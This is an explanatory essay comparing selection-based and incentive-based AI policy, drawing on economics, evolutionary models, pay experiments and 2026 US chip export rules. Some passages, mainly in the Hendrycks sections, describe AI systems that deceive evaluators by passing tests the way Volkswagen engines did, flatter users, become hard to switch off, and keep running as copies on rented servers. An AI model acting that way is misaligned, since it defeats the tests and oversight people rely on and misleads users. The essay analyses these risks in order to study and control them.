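# Shaping What Spreads or Changing What Actors Gain: Two Approaches to AI Policy Compared

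## The two framings and the policies they suggest

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) race to release more capable systems, buyers move on from the weaker ones, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Much of AI policy deals with one suspected effect of this competition, which is that developers take less care because testing takes time and a developer that skips it reaches the market first. Writers who agree on the effect explain it differently. Under the *selection framing*, AI changes because some systems, practices and firms spread faster than others, whatever anyone intended. This suggests controls on the chips, copies and releases through which systems spread. Under the *incentive framing*, AI changes because the people in charge choose according to what they expect to gain or lose. This suggests lawsuits, legal duties and agreements that give them more to lose than to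 gain from carelessness.

### One market, told twice

Suppose there are ten AI firms of equal size. Two release new models without safety tests, and the other eight test for months first. The two that skip testing double their sales every year because they always have the newest model on offer, while the other firms' sales stay flat. After two years, the two firms sell as much as the other eight combined, and untested models have grown from a fifth of the market to half, even though no firm has changed its approach to testing.

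Now suppose that no firm grows. The managers of the eight careful firms look at their hasty rivals and weigh what an earlier release would earn against the chance and cost of an accident, and three of the firms stop testing. Five of the ten firms now skip testing, and untested models again hold half the market.

Market shares alone would not tell an observer which of these things had happened. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates them. Let *z* be 1 for a firm that skips tests and 0 for a firm that does not, and let *w* be the factor by which the firm grows. Then the change in the average of *z*, counting each firm by its size, is

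Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

where a bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance and E the average over all firms. The first term measures how far growth goes together with skipping tests. The second measures how far the firms themselves change. In the first story the hasty firms grow by a factor of 4 and the careful ones by a factor of 1, so average growth is 1.6, the covariance is 0.48, and the first term comes to 0.3 while the second is zero. In the second story every firm has a growth factor of 1. The first term vanishes, three firms in ten move from 0 to 1, and the second term comes to 0.3. Real markets presumably have some of both.

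The equation doesn't refer to genes, which is one reason the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks could apply it to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: members of a population vary, later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants spread faster than others. A variant's *fitness* is how fast it spreads compared with its rivals. Fitness is measured in copies, uses or sales, and a variant can have high fitness without earning its owner a profit or benefiting its users.

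An *incentive* is the difference that a choice makes to what a decision-maker expects to gain or lose. The managers in the second story skip testing if G > p × L, where G is the extra profit from an early release, p is the probability of an accident the firm has to pay for, and L is the size of the bill. An incentive works only if someone forms that expectation and acts on it, which Lewontin's conditions do not require.

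### What selection acts on

In AI, selection can act on anything from a line of text to a whole company. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define selection pressures as forces that determine which characteristics thrive and which disappear over time. They think the strongest at present is gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to lower its error. After training, developers and users keep some models and discard others. They do the same with agents (models equipped to carry out tasks with some independence) and with prompts, the written instructions that steer them. Company practices spread when one firm copies another's release schedule or testing routine, and firms themselves expand or go bankrupt.

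Hammond and colleagues also warn against equating selection with competition, because competition can occur without adaptation. Ten firms in a price war compete fiercely, but if their products are identical and unchanging, there is no variation for selection to act on.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages (lines of systems descended from one another) grow, much as breeders choose which animals will have offspring. A model's fitness therefore depends largely on the decisions of people, who have incentives. The two framings begin to overlap here, because changing those incentives can also change which systems spread.

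### Hendrycks's argument and his remedies

The current debate starts from Hendrycks's paper, in which he argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to steer it. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, as when lions kill the cubs of rival males, and does not imply a motive. A model that only appears useful can win users as well as one that is useful. An assistant built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than a stand-alone one, and so is more likely to be running a year later, whether or not anybody designed it to last. Reciprocity and kinship restrain human selfishness, but Hendrycks expects them to bind AIs to each other more than to people, who would have little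 to offer in return.

However, he switches to the second story of the ten firms when he explains why safety gives way. He writes that some developers will be tempted to "take shortcuts on safety to gain a competitive edge", and that the economic incentives for safety are weaker than the desire for performance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also places the two accounts close together. It describes a pattern of automation and then proposes to "re-frame" it as the result of evolutionary dynamics.

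Hendrycks's remedies also mix the toolkits. He starts with the design of AI motivations, meaning the objectives on which developers train a system. He calls these objectives incentives because they reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour. But training also keeps whatever scores well, which is why Hammond and colleagues count it as selection. The weakness Hendrycks sees in training is the same whether it is described as incentives or selection. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so the tests rewarded cars for passing rather than for polluting less. A deceptive AI might pass its tests in the same way, and testing would then preserve deceptive systems.

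The next category is constraints on action. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks an agent's possible actions and removes the unacceptable ones. Another is automated inspection of a model's inner workings. An artificial conscience operates inside a single system and does not change any firm's profits. Inspection affects selection only if a developer or regulator uses the results to decide which systems to keep.

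The institutions in his last group combine the two approaches the most. Hendrycks wants a coalition of cooperating AIs that can restrain a defector, government approval of AI systems before release, as with new aircraft, and treaties between states. Approval decides which systems reach the public, while a treaty changes what a government can expect if it holds back. In his conclusion he hopes that safety research will help "cull unsafe AI agents", and he urges corporations and nations to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". He also advises against granting AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs are fit. Some later writing puts more emphasis on selection. A 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" recommends complete and centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN.

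In April 2023, an economist objected in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, and named two things any such model should include. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Second, people can deal with AIs through contracts that reward results, as an employer does with an employee whose effort is hard to observe. The first point concerns selection and the second concerns incentives, so the economist moved between the two framings as freely as Hendrycks had. Hendrycks has an answer to the first point, since an AI can please its users by flattering them. The complaint about the missing formal model was fair in 2023, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* is a first attempt to supply one.

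### Firms that the market adopts

Economists had run into the same ambiguity long before. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) sought to show that economic analysis can work even though managers cannot maximize profit as textbooks assume. When the future is uncertain, he argued, each option has a range of possible outcomes, and one option may have a higher average profit while another carries less risk. To survive, however, a firm only has to make a profit, whether through skill or luck, while firms that make losses disappear. The survivors appear to have adapted to their environment, but it may simply have selected them, or "adopted" them, in Alchian's term.

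Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. If the petrol were on a different road, the surviving traffic would be there instead, even though no traveller had changed course. He applies the same idea to wages. If pay rises and every employer truthfully reports that he has not adjusted his workforce, firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital still gain a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. An economist can therefore predict the effect of a tax or a minimum wage without assuming that any firm responds to it.

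He believed that businesspeople act with purpose, so he added purpose back after building the extreme case without it. Firms imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and they try things out. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

*One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history, reports that evolutionary economists hail Alchian's article as the revival of their approach, while mainstream economists cherish it as a defence of profit maximization. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read the article in a way that almost removes the distinction between the two framings. They argue that firms cannot really operate as rational maximizers, but that economists may model them as if they did because markets select the firms that fit. If that were always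 true, the two framings would differ only in wording. Alchian was more careful. He wrote that success emerges from the actions that firms actually try, "not from some set of perfect actions", which implies that a market can select a careful AI developer only if one exists.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to Alchian's travellers, but with language models. Each run began with twenty agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents worked on the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output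 (a word or fragment of a word) cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that charged for errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for tokens. Late prompts in the second market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Rewording alone may explain part of the rise, since accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% when the researchers removed agents at random (though that increase was not statistically significant over ten runs), but it cannot explain the fall. The second market put no price on accuracy, which fell because a model that writes out less of its working gets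 more sums wrong. As Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge, the design is close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, so it gives little idea of how strong selection is among real AI products. But it does show that a payment rule can transform a population even when none of its members responds to payment.

### One idea or two?

Pilgrim and colleagues nonetheless describe the trait with a price on it as "incentivised", though their agents could not have known of any incentive. An earlier policy discussion had mixed the two vocabularies in the same way. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that Hendrycks directs, posted an issue of its newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The newsletter presented AI development first as a collective action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all lose out, and a few paragraphs later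 as natural selection. It also cited a proposal to make developers legally liable for harms their systems cause.

A reader asked whether there was merit in "focusing more on aligning incentives than AI itself", meaning to "alter selection pressures" rather than induce "useful mutations" in particular systems. The reader gave the example of heavily taxing AI that does a job by itself but not AI that helps a human do it. A respondent agreed that such interventions make sense and referred the reader to Hendrycks's sections on internal safety and institutions. The respondent added that US tax law encourages the opposite, since a company that automates a worker's job with AI typically pays less tax.

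Neither of them saw a difference between aligning incentives and altering selection pressures, and for a tax there may be little difference. A tax gives managers a reason to keep people in the work. It also raises costs for firms whose managers ignore it, and those firms then tend to shrink, as in Alchian's example of a wage rise. It is less clear whether the two are also equivalent for a ban on chip exports, a licence, a court judgment or a treaty. A policymaker needs to care which framing is right only if they differ in such cases.

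Sorted by the framing that explains each most directly, the main instruments are these:

| Framing | Instrument | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Gates on chips, cloud capacity or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Developers who lack the input cannot build or copy the system |
| Selection | Deployment filters, such as tests and licences | Only systems that pass may enter use |
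| Selection | Fitness criteria in training, benchmarks and purchasing | Developers and buyers keep the variants that do well on the chosen measure |
| Incentive | Liability | Those who cause harm expect to pay for it |
| Incentive | Legal duties | Those who neglect a precaution expect a penalty |
| Incentive | Taxes and subsidies | Some uses of AI become dearer and others cheaper |
| Incentive | Agreements among developers or among states | Each party holds back on condition that its rivals do the same |

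## When the two framings recommend the same policy and when they differ

A tax can change both what managers choose and which firms grow. To test whether another policy does both, one can suppose that one of these cannot change and ask whether the policy would still work.

In the *fixed-behaviour test*, decision-makers make the same choices as before, whatever they gain or lose under the policy. Firms and systems can still grow, shrink or disappear, so a policy that reduces harm in this test works by selection. In the *fixed-mix test*, firms and systems keep their shares, but decision-makers can change their choices, so a policy that reduces harm works through incentives. In Price's equation, fixing behaviour removes the term E(w · Δz), and fixing the mix removes the covariance.

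Four policies against skipping safety tests come out differently:

| Policy | Fixed-behaviour test | Fixed-mix test |
|---|---|---|
| A tax on each untested release | Passes: firms that go on skipping tests pay more and grow more slowly | Passes: managers weigh the tax against the profit from haste |
| A licence that a system needs before anyone can use it | Passes: untested systems never reach users | Passes: developers test because they expect a refusal otherwise |
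| A fixed quota of chips for each developer | Passes: a developer at its quota cannot train a larger system, whatever it intends | Fails: the developer gets the same chips however it behaves |
| A one-off fine for an untested release | Fails, unless the fine is large enough to shrink the firm | Passes: managers who expect the fine have a reason to test |

Small changes in design can change these results. If a government gives larger quotas to developers that test, the quota becomes a reason to test. If the only penalty for releasing an unlicensed system is a fine, a firm willing to pay it can ignore the licence. An annual fine set as a percentage of turnover works much like the tax.

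Whose behaviour stays fixed also matters. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a version of Price's equation for companies that use AI agents, with separate terms for selection between companies, among the people inside each company, and among its AI agents. Suppose a sales manager never changes her views on honesty but keeps replacing the software agents that close the fewest deals. After a year, her agents may be misleading more customers. A regulator would see that the company's conduct had changed, although the change came from selection among the agents. A fine could still help, but only if it affected the manager and she knew which agents had misled customers.

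### One charge at two speeds

The standard way to calculate the effect of selection is an equation known as *replicator dynamics*. In its simplest form, with time divided into rounds, it is

new share = old share × own fitness ÷ average fitness

A practice gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when it is below. Suppose firms that skip safety tests have a fitness of 1.2, meaning they grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, while careful firms have a fitness of 1.0. A round might be a year or one generation of products. If each group starts with half the market, average fitness is 1.1, and the careful firms' share falls to 0.5 × 1.0 ÷ 1.1, or about 45%, after one round and to about 1% after 25.

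At that point the government introduces a charge that lowers the hasty firms' growth factor by 0.3, from 1.2 to 0.9. Average fitness is now 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.901, so the careful firms' share rises to 0.01 ÷ 0.901, or 1.11%. The ratio of careful to hasty business grows by a factor of 1.0 ÷ 0.9 each round, so it takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.0 ÷ 0.9) = 43.6 rounds to rise from 1:99 to 1:1. Careful firms have less than 3% of the market after ten rounds and 19% after thirty, and reach half in round 44.

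Suppose instead that the same numbers are profits and that managers choose the more profitable option. Every firm then starts testing in the first round, because testing earns 1.0 and not testing earns 0.9. A government would therefore choose the same charge under either framing, but it should expect results at very different speeds.

The speed matters when the government decides how high to set the charge. If managers calculate, any charge above 0.2 is enough, so 0.21 works as well as 0.6. Under pure selection, a charge of 0.21 leaves hasty firms earning 0.99, and careful firms need more than 450 rounds to reach half the market. With a charge of 0.6, they need nine. If the charge is repealed, calculating managers go back to skipping tests immediately, whereas a market that has changed by selection takes time to change back. If careful firms have reached 99% of the market, hasty firms need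 about 25 rounds to recover half.

### Why a price can work on people who ignore it

Becker (1962), in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, gave one reason to expect the framings to agree. People buy less of something when its price rises, and economists usually explain this by assuming that buyers weigh costs and benefits. Becker explained it using only the fact that a household cannot spend beyond its means indefinitely. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes his model as one in which consumers choose at random among all the combinations of goods that use up their budget, with each combination equally likely.

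The same argument applies to AI releases. Suppose a developer has $12 million a year and splits it at random between untested models, which cost $1 million each to release, and tested models, which cost $2 million each. On average it spends $6 million on each kind and releases six untested models and three tested ones. A charge of $1 million per untested model doubles their cost, so the same random split now produces three of each on average. The charge passes the fixed-behaviour test because it changes the mix of systems on the market, even though no developer has grown or shrunk.

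Becker's argument about producers was closer to Alchian's. According to the essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), he reasoned that lower prices drive some producers out, since none can run losses forever. The essay concludes that how individuals decide, or whether they decide at all, hardly matters as long as institutions enforce budget limits and make persistent losses end in closure. Becker himself drew a milder conclusion. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the fall in demand as prices rise fits irrational households as well as rational ones.

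According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker had not eliminated rationality, since his consumers still take prices as given. An AI developer that hides its releases or negotiates an exemption does not take a charge as given, so the budget argument no longer applies. The number of irrational actors matters too. *Irrationality Proofness* (2013) concludes that a competitive market can still produce efficiently with some irrational firms, but not with so many that the technology of the rational firms no longer dominates.

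Becker's reasoning gives the direction in which a charge moves people but not where they end up. The economist Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, asked whether a planner could steer a whole population to the best outcome without knowing what people want or exactly how they make decisions. His example was traffic. Each driver slows the others down and pays nothing for it. Sandholm's toll for a street is

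toll = u × c′(u)

where u is the number of drivers on the street at that moment and c′(u) is the delay that one more driver adds to each of their journeys. If there are 2,000 cars on a bridge and another car slows each of them by 0.3 seconds, the toll is the value of 600 seconds, or ten minutes. Such tolls are feasible. Singapore began charging drivers to enter its centre at peak times in 1975 and switched to electronic collection in 1998, which allows a charge to vary with congestion.

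Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the rule to other harms, including pollution. The charge for an action i is

Pᵢ(x) = −Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

where xⱼ is the share of the population that chooses action j, and Fⱼ is the part of that action's payoff that depends on what other people do. In words, people pay for the harm that one more person choosing i currently does to everyone else.

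The result does not require anyone to calculate an optimum. Sandholm assumes that actions with higher payoffs tend to gain users, and that people keep adjusting as long as somebody could do better by switching. Once people pay for the harm they cause, any switch that benefits the person making it also raises total welfare, so welfare rises as people adjust. If total payoffs are concave, meaning that welfare has a single peak, the population reaches the best outcome from any starting point.

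The economist Arthur Pigou had earlier proposed a charge fixed at the level that would be right in the best outcome. That charge makes the best outcome stable once people reach it, but they may settle somewhere else first. The planner also has to know the best outcome in advance. With Sandholm's tolls, the planner can let traffic settle and then freeze the tolls at the level they have reached.

For AI, this favours a charge on careless releases that rises and falls with the harm they are currently causing. But the planner has to measure that harm. A road authority can time a delay, but the harm from an untested model may be a small chance of a very large accident, which is harder to measure. A single peak is also doubtful for products that become more useful as more people adopt them, because Sandholm's scheme works for harms that people impose on each other, not benefits.

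### Where the advice diverges

The two framings lead to different policies when actors cannot respond, when higher profit does not go with greater expansion, when no safer variant exists, or when selection is slower than the harm.

A penalty deters only people or agents that know about it and can respond to it. The language-model agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market never learned the payment rule, so announcing a penalty could not have deterred them. A more realistic case is a model that anyone can download. Copies may keep running on rented servers long after the person who set them up has lost interest. Cutting off the servers would stop those copies, but a higher fine for careless use would not. An incentive-based policy could reach the same servers by making the company that rents them out pay for the harm, so the two approaches disagree partly about whom to target. (Whether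 a fine can deter an AI agent itself is a question about liability.) By contrast, a state's only military AI laboratory has no competitors and cannot go bankrupt, so policy cannot rely on selection among laboratories and has to change what the laboratory's directors expect.

A firm can grow without making a profit if investors fund it. Suppose the hasty firms already lose money and the charge of 0.3 makes them lose more, but investors cover the losses because they expect these firms to dominate the market later. The firms' payoffs fall while their growth factor stays at 1.2. Careful firms that start with half the market still fall to 14% after ten rounds, as they would with no charge. Sandholm's result also fails in this case, because it depends on actions with higher payoffs gaining users. Becker's producers could not lose money forever, but investors may cover losses for many years.

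The charge can still work through incentives if managers or investors care about eventual profit. If they care mainly about market share, it works through neither incentives nor selection. A regulator using the selection framing would instead look at what the hasty firms need to expand. For example, reducing the chip allocation of a firm that skips tests slows its growth whether or not it is profitable.

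The third condition follows from the replicator equation, which multiplies existing shares. A practice with a share of zero stays at zero, however high the charge on its rivals. Sandholm points out that when people only imitate others who are doing well, strategies that are missing at the start never appear, and a population can remain stuck on an action even if an alternative would always give a higher payoff. Incentives can lead firms to develop a missing practice, because a firm that expects to save 0.3 a round has a reason to pay for research into a safer method.

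Under the selection framing, a government would have to make sure a safer variant exists before introducing the charge, perhaps by funding a careful developer. Funding would also help careful firms spread sooner by raising their starting market share. With a charge of 0.3, they take 66 rounds to reach half the market if they start from 0.1% of it, 44 rounds from 1%, and 21 rounds from 10%. If no existing system can pass a deployment filter, the filter is more drastic than a charge because it amounts to a ban until somebody builds a system that can.

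Even when selection works, it may take too long. Suppose a market made up entirely of hasty firms has a 1% chance of a disaster in each round, and this chance falls in proportion to the hasty firms' share of the market. If careful firms start with 1% of the market, the chance of at least one disaster before they reach half is about 31%. If managers instead calculate what they would gain and all switch in the first round, the chance is close to zero.

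Someone who expected selection to be this slow would not rely on a charge. A filter works faster because it sets the fitness of every failing system to zero, doing in one round what the charge does in dozens. But if careful firms have only 1% of the market when the filter is introduced, it removes the other 99% of supply that day unless the other firms can change their methods in time. Regulators usually hope they will, so even a filter depends on firms responding to incentives if users are to have enough to buy.

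### Measuring the two effects separately

Pay schemes are useful for measuring how much each route contributes, since a bonus can both make the same people work harder and attract different people. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995, the company moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates averaging $20 per pane, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Its computers recorded the output of 3,707 workers over 19 months.

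Lazear first compared all the work done on piece rates with all the work done on hourly wages, adjusting for the month and year. Output per day was higher under piece rates by 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. He then compared each worker's output under the two pay schemes, which removes the effect of any change in the workforce. The difference fell to 0.20, so about five-ninths of the gain came from the same people installing more glass. Some of the rest came from changes in who worked there. Piece rates raised turnover overall but made productive installers less likely to leave relative to unproductive ones.

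The working paper gives the two figures as gains of 36% and 20%. The exact conversions from the logarithmic scale are about 43% and 22%, which fits the 44% total in the published article, Lazear (2000), *Performance Pay and Productivity*. ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*, a summary from a pay-software company, likewise attributes about half of the published gain to incentives.

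Paid sick hours at Safelite fell by almost 60%, but individual workers took about as much sick leave as before. The total fell because the workers who took the most sick time left the company and the new hires took less. The change in pay therefore reduced sick leave almost entirely through selection, whereas about half of its effect on the other outcome came through incentives.

Safelite's change was not an experiment, however. New managers had arrived beforehand, and the company chose which areas would switch first, so part of the gain that Lazear could not trace to individual workers may reflect the order of the rollout. In *Output-based Pay*, Lazear (2002) also doubted that tying executives' pay more closely to company profits would give them the right incentives, because each can still free-ride on the others. The paper's subtitle offers retention and sorting as alternative explanations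 for such pay. His doubt about incentives matters for AI policy, which often assumes that a penalty on a company will change what its managers do.

*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) used a study design that separated the two effects. The researchers worked with the Rwandan government to compare two contracts for primary school teachers that had the same expected cost. The performance contract paid a bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of a year's salary, to the top-scoring fifth of teachers in a district. Half of a teacher's score depended on how much pupils learned and half on the teacher's attendance, lesson planning and classroom practice. The fixed contract paid every teacher 20,000 francs.

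The researchers first randomised how jobs were advertised across 18 local labour markets. Seven advertised the performance contract, seven the fixed contract and four a mixture. After the new teachers had started work, the researchers randomly assigned the contracts again, without warning, this time by school. Of the 164 schools, 85 got the performance contract and 79 the fixed one, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed payment now worked for a bonus, and vice versa. An extra payment of 80,000 francs for staying to the end of the year ensured that nobody lost out, and no teacher refused the new terms.

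Comparing teachers who worked under the same contract but had answered different advertisements measures the effect of selection, while comparing teachers who had answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts measures the effect of incentives. In the second year, working under the performance contract raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.28). Recruiting teachers under that contract added 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16), so selection may have had no effect. Averaged over both years, the estimates were 0.11 for incentives and 0.01 for selection.

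The advertisements attracted somewhat different people. At the start, the researchers gave each teacher 2,000 francs to divide between themselves and school supplies for pupils. Teachers who had answered the performance advertisement gave about 10 percentage points less to the pupils, but they taught at least as well as the others. About 80% of teachers were still in their jobs at the start of the second year, whichever contract they worked under.

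Selection therefore accounted for up to half of the output gain at Safelite and a fifth of the second-year gain in Rwanda, though even that fifth is uncertain. The short length of the Rwanda trial may explain some of the difference. Leaver and colleagues note that a permanent scheme could influence who trains as a teacher, an effect that a two-year trial cannot measure. Selection may well account for a larger share of the total in AI, because a company can run a thousand copies of its most successful agent by the next morning, while a school cannot duplicate its best teacher. Neither study shows how much larger that share would be.

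A public agency that buys AI systems could find out by using the Rwandan design. It would advertise some tenders with penalties for errors and others without, choose the suppliers, and then draw lots to set the terms of the final contracts. It would compensate suppliers who got worse terms than they had applied for.

### Choosing good types or punishing bad conduct

Voters face a similar choice with politicians. They can vote for the candidate who seems most honest and competent, or they can punish an incumbent who has done badly so that future incumbents take more care. In his 1999 essay *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist James Fearon called these selecting good types and sanctioning poor performance, and he showed that the two aims can conflict. To punish reliably, voters must be willing to remove an incumbent who still looks better than the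 challenger. If all candidates are alike, voters lose nothing by doing this. Once candidates differ even slightly, voters who think about the next term will keep the better one, and the threat of punishment weakens.

Fearon suspected that many voters think mainly about types. They tend to support term limits, even though a politician who cannot run again no longer risks losing re-election, and they distrust politicians who seem too eager to stay in office.

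In a 2009 article on what she called the selection model of representation, Jane Mansbridge, another political scientist, set out when each approach works better. Selection works better when voters can find candidates who already share their aims, and when watching them closely afterwards would be difficult or expensive. Sanctions work better when the two sides' aims conflict and conduct is easy to observe. Close monitoring may also weaken the good motives that made someone worth choosing.

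In this literature, selection is a voter's deliberate choice, so it resembles licensing more than market competition. A licensing authority for AI could easily run into Fearon's problem. Suppose the most careful of three developers breaks a reporting rule. If the authority withdraws the firm's licence, it punishes the breach and warns the other two, but it also sends the firm's customers to less careful rivals. If it renews the licence, users keep the safest system, but all three developers learn that the most careful firm can break the rule and keep its licence. A separate fine would work better, because the authority could punish the breach without losing its best licensee. On Mansbridge's criteria, a missing report is a good target for a fine because it is easy to detect. How a firm treats employees who raise safety concerns is much harder to observe from outside, so the authority has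 more reason there to choose carefully which firms to license.

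## Controlling computing power and the copying of AI systems

Restrictions on access to chips, cloud capacity or model weights apply before anyone can build or copy an AI system, while a licence applies to a finished one. Suppliers enforce these restrictions, usually under a government's orders. Chip makers control access to hardware, cloud companies to rented capacity, and developers to their own models' weights until they publish them.

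The effect of denying an AI lineage an input depends on which input is denied. A developer that cannot buy more chips can keep running its existing models, but it must divide its chips between serving customers and training successors, so later generations arrive more slowly or stay smaller. Copies on rented servers stop running when the last host closes the account. Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from starting new branches of its lineage but does not affect the branches they already have.

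### Why governments start with chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, and anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power ("compute") is easier to govern for four reasons. Large training runs can be detected, because they need thousands of chips in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Suppliers can withhold chips, because chips are physical objects. Chips can also be counted. Finally, very few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

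A government that controls chips can see who can train large AI systems, direct computing power to the uses it prefers, and enforce other rules by cutting off violators. But the number of chips is a crude measure of danger, because the same cluster can train a hacking agent or a weather model.

### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States runs the largest program of this kind. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security started a series of export controls meant to limit the chips that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the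 licensing system.

Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this workaround as the reason for a new rule, which took effect on that date. An exporter now needs a licence, wherever the chips are going, if it knows that they will end up in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, from another country under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

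"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

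The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of chips being passed on from these countries higher than normal. Exporters and data centres must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. These checks are the closest thing to a control on access to cloud capacity, but they rely on private companies to investigate customers they have a financial reason to accept.

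Chips already abroad, in Malaysia for example, are harder to control because the government cannot easily take them back. Instead, it threatens to restrict operators' future purchases. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some companies seem to have taken the threat seriously. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips within weeks, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

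US restrictions still have several gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A separate rule that would extend the restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies is on hold until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The US government also allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes a bill to bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months, which was close to being added to the annual defence bill in early December.

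The November rule also formally abolished the American control on model weights, while China is moving towards one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them concerning models and agents. Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt. The draft would therefore restrict copying models overseas, whereas the American rules cover hardware and remote use of that hardware.

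### Finding chips that have moved

Investigators have good evidence that restricted chips reach China, but not of how many. Nanos and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells supply-chain data, estimate that China has received restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be roughly a million chips, assuming each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

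Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as going to China. Most of this gap could arise without false declarations, because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may export. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The larger estimate of 1.5 gigawatts depends partly on private sources.

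Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a House committee on 1 December that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026). The article's headline goes further than his testimony. Two days later, at a hearing introduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China.

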